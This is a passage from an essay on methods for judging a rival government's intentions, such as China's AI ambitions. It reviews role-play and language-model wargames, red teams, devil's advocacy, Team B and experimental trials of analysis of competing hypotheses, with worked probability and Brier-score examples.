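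RAND's findings come from note-takers' records of what players said and recommended. They do not show whether anyone's beliefs about China changed or became more accurate. Before-and-after measurement is possible. Biziouras (2013), in *Bureaucratic Politics and Decision Making Under Uncertainty in a National Security Crisis*, surveyed US Naval Academy students before and after a role-play and compared two classes with the same instructor. However, he measured what they had learned about international relations, not how well they could predict a rival.

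An online experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, is closer to the subject but much smaller, with 42 volunteers. Before estimating the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation, about half of them imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. The scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely, but it was a single written question rather than a game, and higher estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

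### Language models as the adversary

Because a language model can play a foreign leader at any hour, several teams have used one to play the adversary. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, a model played Russia against defence attachés in a NATO exercise. The exercise covered about 24 hours of a crisis over an Arctic platform of uncertain purpose, played in five turns. The organisers assessed whether the model's behaviour fitted recognisable patterns of Russian strategy.

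That is a reasonable first check, but it compares the model with experts' beliefs about Russia rather than with Russia's actual behavior. The model could pass by repeating a misconception the experts share, and it might fail even if it correctly predicted that Russia would break with past practice.

*Snow Globe* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a system in which models can play teams and umpire open-ended games. Participants reported that the AI enriched the experience, but that is little evidence of whether its players behave like foreign governments.

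*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which leading models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises between fictional states. The models behaved in systematically different ways. An analyst who used them to predict China would get different answers from different models, and she could not tell from a fictional crisis which to believe. The paper treats how far models imitate human strategic reasoning as an open question.

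In an older game, described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans repeatedly raised the stakes and signalled that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was one exercise with a model that is now long out of date, and without a real crisis to compare against, we can't tell which team judged China better.

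None of these projects measured how often a model correctly predicted a real government's decision. Past conflicts would make a poor test, because a model's training data may include them and the model could recognise even a disguised case. Researchers would need to use disputes that are still undecided.

Models would make it easy to run a thousand sessions instead of ten, but repetition removes only random error. If the sessions' average forecast differs from the true probability by a fixed bias b, and p is the share of sessions expected to end in a given decision, then with n independent sessions

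expected squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/n

Ten unbiased sessions with p = 0.6 have an expected squared error of 0.024. A thousand AI sessions with the same p and a bias of 0.2 have a larger expected squared error, about 0.040, nearly all of it from the bias. Human players are also biased, and nobody yet knows whether their biases are larger than the AI's.

### An exercise that someone could score

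Suppose the US Commerce Department announces that it will stop licensing Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China. An organiser could recruit 80 people and split them into ten sessions. In each session, two people would play the American government, two the Chinese government, two a leading American laboratory and two a leading Chinese one.

Before receiving roles, all 80 players would privately estimate the chances that Beijing will announce new limits on exports of a critical mineral within 90 days, that Washington will loosen the rule within six months, and that the Chinese laboratory will release a model it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Another 40 people, chosen at random from the same pool, would make the same estimates and then spend the hour on role thinking instead of playing.

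Players would read their roles, then one of two versions of a one-page account of the new rule. They could meet for an hour, openly or in private. Each group would then write down its decision in its own words before matching it to a list of options that included "something else". Armstrong doubts that role-play helps much when many parties are involved, so the organiser might also run a few sessions with only the two governments and score them separately.

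If the Chinese government's players restrict mineral exports in six of the ten sessions, the forecast could be (6 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 58 percent. Adding 1 and 2 keeps a unanimous result from producing a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. If the role thinkers' average forecast is 35 percent and Beijing does restrict exports, the Brier scores would be 0.18 for the role-play and 0.42 for role thinking. If Beijing does not, they would be 0.34 and 0.12. Everyone would also estimate the chances again after the hour, which would show whether playing had changed their beliefs and, once the outcomes were known, whether it had made them more accurate.

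Testing the two methods on one chip rule would give very little evidence about which is better, because answers to questions about the same rule tend to be right or wrong together. The organiser would have to repeat the exercise with new measures as governments announce them. If the methods were equally good, role-play would score better on every one of six unrelated measures only about once in 64 tries.

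A partner in Beijing could run the same sessions with Chinese players in all four roles. If the Americans playing China retaliated in eight of ten sessions and the Chinese players in the same role did so in three, American analysts would have a specific disagreement to investigate before the 90 days ended.

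## Red teams and devil's advocates

A role-play takes a roomful of people and most of an hour to produce one forecast. Governments more often ask a few people, called a red team, to challenge a judgment on paper. The term "red team" covers three different jobs.

Suppose American analysts estimate that China is not racing to build superintelligence. A devil's advocate would build the best case that China is racing. A "red hat" analyst would write as the adversary, perhaps drafting the memo that a Chinese technology minister might send Xi Jinping about American laboratories. A team assigned to attack American policy would look for ways to defeat it, for example by trying to buy banned chips through a shell company. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's guide to analytic techniques, lists devil's advocacy as a contrarian technique and reserves "red team analysis" for thinking as the adversary.

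Red hat analysis bears most directly on a rival's intentions, because it produces a guess about how the rival reasons. Devil's advocacy addresses intentions only when the disputed estimate is about them. Attacking a plan mostly reveals what a rival could do. For example, if a shell company can get restricted chips, the export rule can be evaded regardless of what Beijing intends.

An analyst who writes a red hat memo alone does much the same thing as Green and Armstrong's role thinkers, who did little better than guessing. Red teamers have therefore tried to make the exercise more systematic.

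### Four ways of seeing

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* sets out a grid called "four ways of seeing". The university was a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its students named two parties, filled in the grid as a group one cell at a time, and then compared the cells to look for agreement, opposition and possible misunderstanding.

Take the dispute over whether Chinese companies use distillation to copy American models. A group of American analysts might start with these guesses:

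| Question | First guess | Something to check |
|---|---|---|
| How do we see ourselves? | We paid for the research and are protecting it from theft | Whether American officials privately value the accusation as grounds for more chip controls |
| How do we see them? | Their companies keep up by copying, and their government lets them | Whether Chinese models keep improving after American companies block the copying |
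| How do they see us? | The Americans trained on the whole world's writing, and now they call copying theft to hold China back | What Chinese officials write about the accusation for each other |
| How do they see themselves? | Our engineers do more with fewer chips, and we give many of our models away | Whether Chinese engineers say they depend on American outputs |

In these guesses, both sides believe they earned their success. The most likely misunderstanding is over a crackdown on distillation, which Americans would see as protecting property and Chinese officials would see as another step in containment. If so, a private complaint with evidence against one company might get further than a public accusation against all of them.

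But Americans filled in all four cells, so the last two contain only American guesses about Chinese beliefs. The handbook warns that the grid requires thorough research and that most disputes have more than two parties. For instance, a Chinese chip maker may welcome American export controls because they drive customers to its products, while a Chinese laboratory that needs Nvidia's chips fears them.

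The Army decided in 2020 to stop funding the school and spend its $2.5 million budget on other priorities. Coffee or Die Magazine, a military news outlet, reported the complaints. Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer, called the decision "shortsighted", and Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from the school's course for red team leaders, wrote that it was widely regarded as the gold standard. Abbe wants the Army to bring the course back. She also notes that the military's earlier culture programmes, if they evaluated themselves at all, tended to count attendees rather than test whether anyone thought more flexibly or worked better. So neither the closure nor the graduates' praise is evidence about whether the course made officers' judgments more accurate.

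Red teaming techniques can stay in use without a school to teach them. Britain's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) moved away from formal red teams towards methods that any individual or team can use.

### Whether an assigned critic helps

Researchers have run far more experiments on devil's advocacy than on red hat analysis. Many of these experiments compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a complete counter-plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans.

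Charles Schwenk combined the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. In one common task, participants read an expert's advice, either with or without a critique of it, and then predicted a business figure from several numerical clues. He found that devil's advocacy produced better results than unchallenged expert advice, but that dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over such advice. The prediction tasks had right answers, so the results are some evidence about accuracy, but the participants were not judging a government that might want to deceive them.

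Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of practising managers supported dialectical inquiry. The difference may come from managers' experience or from the weaker design of case studies, which usually cannot show what would have happened without the technique. The choice of technique may also depend on how much time a group has. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task, and those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

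Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people respond differently to a critic who means it. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted every argument that participants saw. Two of the other group members seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a large award, or made the same case because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

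Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position than the sincere-dissenter group did.

One explanation was that participants doubted whether the devil's advocate believed the argument. In the second experiment, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed identical dissenting comments in every condition. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the comments, some knew that she disagreed, and others did not know her view. What they knew about her view made no difference to the number or quality of solutions they suggested afterwards. Only participants who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones. Assigning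 the role seems to have been enough to remove the benefit, even when participants knew that the critic believed her comments.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) also found an advantage for real disagreement, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, while others included a minority who disagreed. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option, and members' confidence helped explain the difference.

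These results are compatible with Schwenk's. An assigned critic may be better than no critic but worse than a colleague who really disagrees. An agency that believes China is not racing, and wants that view challenged, should therefore look first for an analyst who already thinks China is racing.

A real office may have no analyst who sincerely disagrees, or she may be afraid to speak. The best argument for appointing a devil's advocate may be that it gives a junior analyst permission to voice a doubt she already has. Nemeth's experiments could not measure that benefit, because the experimenters scripted the dissent and the dissenters always spoke. The experiments also had no correct answer to check conclusions against, so they show that sincere dissent makes people think more widely, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

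### Team B and the Soviet Union

People often cite two intelligence cases when they argue about red teams. Each is a single event, so the cases can illustrate how challenges work but cannot prove that challenges improve judgment.

Wohlstetter's finding that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been too low helped persuade critics that the CIA was complacent. William Colby, the agency's director, rejected an outside review in 1975. The next year Gerald Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, and the new director, George Bush, agreed to one, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Three outside teams examined Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The team on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

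Its report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2025), openly states that the members were to decide whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were "more ambitious and therefore implicitly more threatening" than the official estimates suggested. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought seriously about winning a nuclear war. They accused the CIA's analysts of mirror imaging for assuming that the Soviets cared about nuclear stability as Americans did.

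Much of the later evidence contradicted the team's judgments. The team expected the Soviets to have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about half that many. It argued that the Soviet Union did not face the West's financial constraints, but by 1983 the CIA had concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed sharply, starting around the time the team was writing. The team also found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway.

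The evidence on intentions is more mixed. After the Cold War, a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. But the officials also described serious preparations for fighting a nuclear war, which fits part of Team B's argument. The encyclopaedia entry *Team B* quotes the historian Derek Leebaert, who accepts that the team made mistakes but claims that Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues".

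An internal CIA review in 1989 found that official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. On that question, Team B was pushing for even higher estimates, which would have made them less accurate.

The choice of members was a separate problem. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* criticised the exercise for drawing them from only one part of the range of opinion. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Soviet aims are worse than the estimate states. If a team of hawks would report that they are worse with probability 0.98 when it is true and 0.9 when it is false, its verdict should raise her estimate only to

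(0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 32 percent

If a more balanced team had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of reaching that verdict, she should move her estimate to 50 percent when it does. She can still learn from the hawks' evidence and arguments, but almost nothing from the fact that they were alarmed.

Nobody appointed a team to argue that Soviet aims were *less* ambitious than the CIA believed. This weakens the defense that Team B's mandate was to make a case, as a barrister does, because a court also hears the other side. An American administration that commissions a red team on Chinese AI should ask for both the more alarming and the less alarming case. If it asks for only one, the result will mostly reflect what it wanted to hear.

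### Bin Laden in Abbottabad

In early 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Before President Obama decided whether to send troops, the National Counterterrorism Center had a small red team re-examine the evidence. Published accounts differ in details but put the red team's lowest estimate of the odds that bin Laden was there at about 40 percent. The CIA's lead analyst was about 95 percent sure, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, was about 60 percent sure. Obama told his advisers the odds were roughly fifty-fifty and ordered the raid.

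Because bin Laden was there, the lead analyst's estimate had a Brier score of 0.0025, Morell's had 0.16, and the red team's lowest estimate had 0.36. If he had not been there, the scores would have been 0.90, 0.36 and 0.16. Nobody can tell from one raid whether the red team was too cautious or the lead analyst was overconfident and lucky.

Even so, the red team usefully gave a number, which Team B had not done. Obama could see that the sceptics still thought there was a substantial chance that bin Laden was in the house, and he could ask whether 40 percent justified the risk. If a raid was worthwhile at both 40 and 95 percent, he did not have to settle the analysts' argument.

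The question was also much easier to check than one about intentions, because soldiers could go and look.

### How red teams fail

Officials can ignore a red team or keep it from having any effect. On 4 October 1973, American intelligence agencies judged a major war between Israel and its neighbours unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes how Colby then asked for "an automatic challenge" to agreed views. In January 1974 one member of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. But when the staff interviewed senior managers about making the role permanent, most opposed it. The managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect, and the agencies never adopted a formal system. The CIA did create a permanent Red Cell for alternative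 analysis after the attacks of September 2001.

The managers had reasonable objections as well as bureaucratic ones. Some argued that playing devil's advocate drives people towards increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. Nemeth's experiments could not test this, because her critics followed a script. Others thought analysts should test one another's judgments while drafting, instead of waiting for an outsider to attack the finished paper, but this works only if the analysts disagree about something.

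Red teamers may also share the assumptions they are supposed to challenge. If everyone on an American team believes that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, they will probably write the same thing in their memo for a Chinese minister. Their agreement with the original analysts would look like confirmation, although both groups started from the same belief. Recruiting people who read Chinese or have worked in Chinese laboratories could help. Abbe adds that leaders should not always give the job to the same person or office, and should not use the exercise to refute every objection to the plan they already prefer.

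A red team can do harm by adding frightening possibilities without saying how likely they are. One intelligence officer asked in 1974 what an agency could do with a devil's advocate's conclusion: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" Ordinary estimates can have the same fault. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on analysis of the Soviet Union, quotes a December 1950 estimate that "the possibility cannot be disregarded" that Moscow had already decided on general war. A president reading that could not tell whether the chance was 1 percent or 40 percent.

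Suppose a red team describes ten ways China might be hiding a sprint to superintelligence, each with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them is true is at most 10 percent. An official who hears ten vivid stories and no numbers may conclude that the chance is far higher.

Defenders reply that red teams exist to prevent surprise, and that an unlikely danger can deserve attention if it would be catastrophic. Several managers interviewed by Colby's staff agreed, and would have allowed a worst-case analysis where a mistake would seriously harm American interests. I think this is right, but it justifies preparing for a secret Chinese programme rather than believing that one exists. A red team could help with that preparation and still attach a probability to each scenario.

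No published trial appears to have measured whether red teams judge a foreign government's intentions more accurately than the analysts they challenge. The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of a different method, simulated interaction, and from students predicting business figures. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that agencies strongly encouraged written analytic procedures, including devil's advocacy, but had made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis.

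## Structured analytic techniques and the trials of competing hypotheses

Devil's advocacy is one of a group of structured analytic techniques (SATs), the written, step-by-step procedures that intelligence agencies use to expose assumptions and limit bias. American analysts could choose whether to use them until the agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001 and then wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a mistake that helped lead to the invasion of 2003. Part of the case against Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed to have worked on biological weapons. Many people blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and discount the rest. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to use SATs, and Britain and other allies made similar reforms, according to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018),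 in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

The agencies adopted most of the techniques because they seemed plausible. Artner and colleagues quote two leading advocates, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven fault in human thinking and appears to reduce that fault. In years of working with the people who promote SATs, Mandel and Dhami often met the attitude that analysts had nothing to lose by using them.

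Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, and several teams have tested it. Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

### Scoring a rival's intentions

An American analyst might use ACH to work out why China is building so many data centres. She would start by listing hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. In a simple version, H1 is that the data centres are for commerce, and for insurance in case China loses access to foreign computing power, and H2 is that China wants a decisive military lead. A real list would be longer. For example, it might include the possibility that provincial officials are building data centres to please Beijing without knowing who will use them.

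Next she lists her evidence. Some of the sites are near military bases, a general has praised the programme, and the operators turn away foreign visitors. But the operators have also leased most of the capacity to banks, shops and hospitals for ten years.

She then draws a matrix with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. One row at a time, she marks how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Finally, she adds up only the negative marks and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

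| Evidence | H1: commerce and insurance | H2: decisive military lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sites near military bases | −1 | +1 |
| A general's praise | −1 | +1 |
| No foreign visitors | −1 | +1 |
| Ten-year leases to banks, shops and hospitals | +2 | −2 |
| Total of negative marks | −3 | −2 |

H2 wins. It would also win if she simply counted the items against each hypothesis, because there are three against H1 and one against H2.

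The full method has eight steps. Before settling on a conclusion, the analyst should remove any evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart, and check whether the result depends on how she interpreted one or two items. She should then report her conclusions about all the hypotheses and list future events that would support or undermine them.

Ignoring the positive marks resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Mandel and colleagues think ACH misapplies this point. Popper was writing about universal laws, but an analyst usually wants to know about one country at one time, and a single observation rarely rules anything out. For example, China could lease computers to banks and still be seeking a military lead.

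### Weighing the same evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for how far new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if H1 is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H2 is true. Suppose the analyst thinks each of the three weak items had a 60 percent chance of turning up if China wants a military lead and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. Each then favours H2 by 1.2 to 1. She thinks the leases had a 50 percent chance under H1 and only a 10 percent chance under H2, so they favour H1 by 5 to 1. If she began with even odds, and the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, then

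odds of H1 to H2 = 1 × 5 × (1/1.2)³ ≈ 2.9

Odds of 2.9 to 1 equal a probability of 2.9 / 3.9, or about 74 percent. The evidence that led her to prefer H2 in the matrix should have made her fairly confident of H1.

The matrix went wrong because its marks are too coarse. Under Bayes' rule, an item's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and log 5 is nearly nine times log 1.2. The leases should therefore count almost nine times as much as the general's speech, but they count only twice as much because they are marked −2 and the speech is marked −1.

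A careful user of ACH could avoid this mistake, because the guidance also asks analysts to weigh evidence. In its handbook, the British defence ministry tells them to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, which is the question in Bayes' rule, and to pay most attention to the items that best separate the hypotheses. If the analyst dropped the three weak items, H1 would win. H1 would also win under a popular software version of ACH, which adjusts each mark for the credibility and relevance of the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) includes a scoring table for this version, which gives −4 to a highly inconsistent item rated high on both and −0.5 to an inconsistent item rated low on both. The totals would then be −1.5 for H1 and −4 for H2.

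But dropping weak evidence can also mislead her. Nine independent items as weak as the general's speech would together slightly outweigh the leases, since 1.2⁹ is about 5.2.

Mandel and colleagues also show how people who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Three analysts all think that five items mildly contradict hypothesis A and that three items contradict hypothesis B a bit more strongly. They all give A a total of −5, and differ only in how strong a contradiction has to be to score −2 instead of −1. The first analyst gives B −6 and so prefers A, the second gives B −5 and has a tie, and the third gives B −3 and prefers B.

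Bayes' rule is also hard to apply, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody can look up. If the analyst had started out 80 percent sure of H2, the same evidence would leave H1 at only 42 percent. ACH has no step for such prior beliefs. She may also have underestimated the probability of the leases under H2. If a China seeking a military lead would arrange commercial leases as cover, raising that probability from 10 to 30 percent would lower her confidence in H1 from 74 to 49 percent.

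The weak items may also not be independent. Chinese officials might treat every large computing site as sensitive, and so build it near a base, keep foreigners out and have a general praise it. She would then learn little more from all three items than from one of them, and H1 would rise to about 81 percent. If she writes these estimates down, a colleague who disagrees with her conclusion can find out which number they disagree about.

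### The trial with fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had worked in the job for an average of 14 months. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half tackled the problem however they liked, and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to estimate the probability that a man from an invented region belonged to each of its four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew each tribe's share of the population, known as its base rate, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90 percent of people in two of the tribes and 10 percent in the other two. A truth serum ensured that he had answered honestly. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46, 31, 15 and 8 percent for the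 four tribes.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) then examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers.

| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error per probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100 percent) | 177 percent | 154 percent |
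| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The ACH group's larger error could easily be due to chance. With 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The result is still evidence against a big benefit, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2-point reduction in average error with ACH to an 11-point increase. Both groups did badly. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average, and an analyst who ignored all the evidence and wrote 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by only about 14.

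The totals of 177 and 154 percent are examples of the unpacking effect, in which people give more probability to a set of possibilities when they consider each one separately. When the same analysts estimated only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their answers added up to nearly 100 percent. An official who asks for separate estimates of five ways China might be sprinting to superintelligence should therefore expect a total that is too high.

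ACH did improve one skill, judging how useful each clue was. The trained analysts' ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Yet the trained analysts who rated the clues well were hardly any more accurate than those who rated them badly. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows makes people think about each piece of evidence, but gives them no good way to combine the pieces.

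Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five chose a tribe using contradicting evidence alone, and 19 also counted supporting evidence, which is the better approach under Bayes' rule. Only one applied the scoring scale consistently to all the evidence. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, whereas every control analyst whose working the researchers could check reached a conclusion consistent with that working. Heuer's chapter recommends ACH partly because it leaves an audit trail showing how an analyst reached a judgment, but in those nine cases the trail would have led a supervisor to a different conclusion from the analyst's.

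The trial therefore tested what happens when an agency teaches ACH for half a day, not what would happen if analysts followed it perfectly. The first is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for the course.

Supporters can object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. Their reply is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about thinking of hypotheses, because participants were given all the hypotheses in this problem. An analyst judging China's data centres might benefit from ACH mainly because it made her think of the provincial officials.

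### Other trials of the method

Earlier results were mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 study by Robert Folker as finding that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Artner and colleagues report that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of Folker's two experiments and had little effect in the other. A 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, with 24 participants, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people without experience as analysts, partly because experienced analysts showed less of it to begin with.

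*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a step-by-step method based on Bayes' rule. Neither made people more accurate, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Even if Bayes' rule is the right way to combine evidence, it can be hard to turn into a procedure that helps people. ACH users also tended to count two clues that always went together as separate evidence, even more so when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

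Karvetski and Mandel's other experiment used evidence closer to what analysts normally see. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, whether people suspected of painting graffiti were gang members or street artists. Participants were given background checks described in words such as "likely" and tips from informants, with reliability ratings. The questions had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether each participant's judgments were consistent with one another and with the participant's own interpretation of the evidence.

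ACH did not improve results on any of these tests. When two cases were identical except that the labels were swapped, the ACH group's answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points and the control group's by 18, a gap that just missed statistical significance. In the matrix, evidence that a participant thought as likely to be wrong as right had about a third as much influence as evidence the participant thought certain, when it should have had none. Chang and colleagues (2018) had criticised agencies for "noise neglect", which means worrying about bias but overlooking how a complicated procedure can make judgments more erratic.

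Other researchers have also found little benefit from ACH. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect after learning either ACH or facts about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might confirm his guilt, and their estimates of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. Because the comparison group had also learned about bias, this trial cannot show whether ACH is better than no training.

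The ACH matrix may work better with hypotheses in rows instead of columns. In a 2024 experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university judged problems presented in the ACH layout, in that layout turned on its side, or in plain paragraphs. The researchers designed one problem so that one hypothesis had more supporting evidence, but anyone who took proper account of contradicting evidence would choose the other. Most people who saw the ACH layout or plain paragraphs chose the hypothesis with more supporting evidence, while most who saw hypotheses in rows chose the other. The researchers did not preregister the experiment, so another team should repeat it before any agency changes its forms.

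The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets to test for the bias that ACH is meant to reduce. About 66 percent balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH prescribes. However, the researchers had already labelled every item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent. Confirmation bias may be most harmful earlier, when an analyst decides what to look for and whether a new Chinese data centre counts as evidence of a military plan.

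John Wilcox and David Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments. It concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful, and it advised agencies not to require analysts to learn or use it. Mandel helped run several of the experiments himself. The results from Whitesmith and Maegherman make that less of a worry, but nobody appears to have repeated the 50-analyst trial with new analysts.

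### Better reasoning and better answers

The most favourable assessment comes from Coulthart, who wrote in 2017 that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base". His dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew on a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues reject his conclusion about ACH because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. I think they are right, though Coulthart could not have known about the larger trials that followed.

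His more detailed findings fit the later evidence better. He found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The finding is close to what Bayes' rule implies and is a reason to doubt ACH's practice of adding up only the negative marks. He also found that people are less creative when they work face to face, so analysts might do better to list their hypotheses separately before they meet.

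Two newer techniques appeared to improve people's reasoning. One, called TRACE, does not require analysts to follow steps in a fixed order. In an online experiment, American graduates using it produced higher-quality reasoning than people using an ordered technique or no technique. The other, "Contending Analyses", combines a technique with crowdsourcing, so that groups reason and write a report together on an online platform. *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* reports that professional analysts produced much better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their usual methods. The effect was 1.37 standard deviations, which means that the average report from the platform would be better reasoned than about 91 percent of those written with the usual methods. The result is impressive, but the analysts on the platform had a new technique, new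 software and a group to work with, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Artner and colleagues reviewed finished American intelligence reports: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, which produces interagency assessments, and 20 more from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. In the minority of reports that openly used SATs, analysts considered a wider range of outcomes, while in the others they tended to assume that current trends would continue. In a report the reviewers considered one of the best, analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely held view, set out the evidence for and against each, and worked out what would follow if that assumption were wrong. Analysts could examine the assumption that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest in the same way.

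Another report presented scenarios from a foreign government's point of view. Readers could not tell whether spies had learned that the government was considering those scenarios or American analysts had imagined them. The same ambiguity in a report on China's AI plans could lead an official to mistake an American guess for Chinese policy.

None of these studies measured whether the conclusions were correct. Artner and colleagues also knew which reports had used SATs, and the analysts who wrote those reports may have had more time or an easier subject. An analyst can write a clear, well-organised report that covers three explanations for China's data centres and still choose the wrong one. The fifty-analyst trial did test accuracy, and found that training made people better at rating the clues but no better at naming the tribe.

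Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that accuracy is a poor test of an analytic technique, because circumstances change and a single probability is hard to prove wrong. He suggested judging the quality of the analysis instead. He was right that one outcome proves little, but researchers can score many forecasts or use problems with known answers. If they grade only the reasoning, they may reward analysts for writing reports that graders like.

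Considering more outcomes can even make forecasts worse. In 2005, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, described two experiments in which people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures rather than to predict one. That is a good defence if policymakers understand this purpose, but vivid scenarios without probabilities can mislead them, as a red team's scenarios can.

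### Replacing one bias with its opposite

Chang and Tetlock warned in 2016 that a technique can overcorrect, making overconfident analysts underconfident. Most structured analytic techniques push only toward more doubt. Analysts learn to question their first idea, look for contradictions and add alternatives, but these techniques include no step for judging when to stop.

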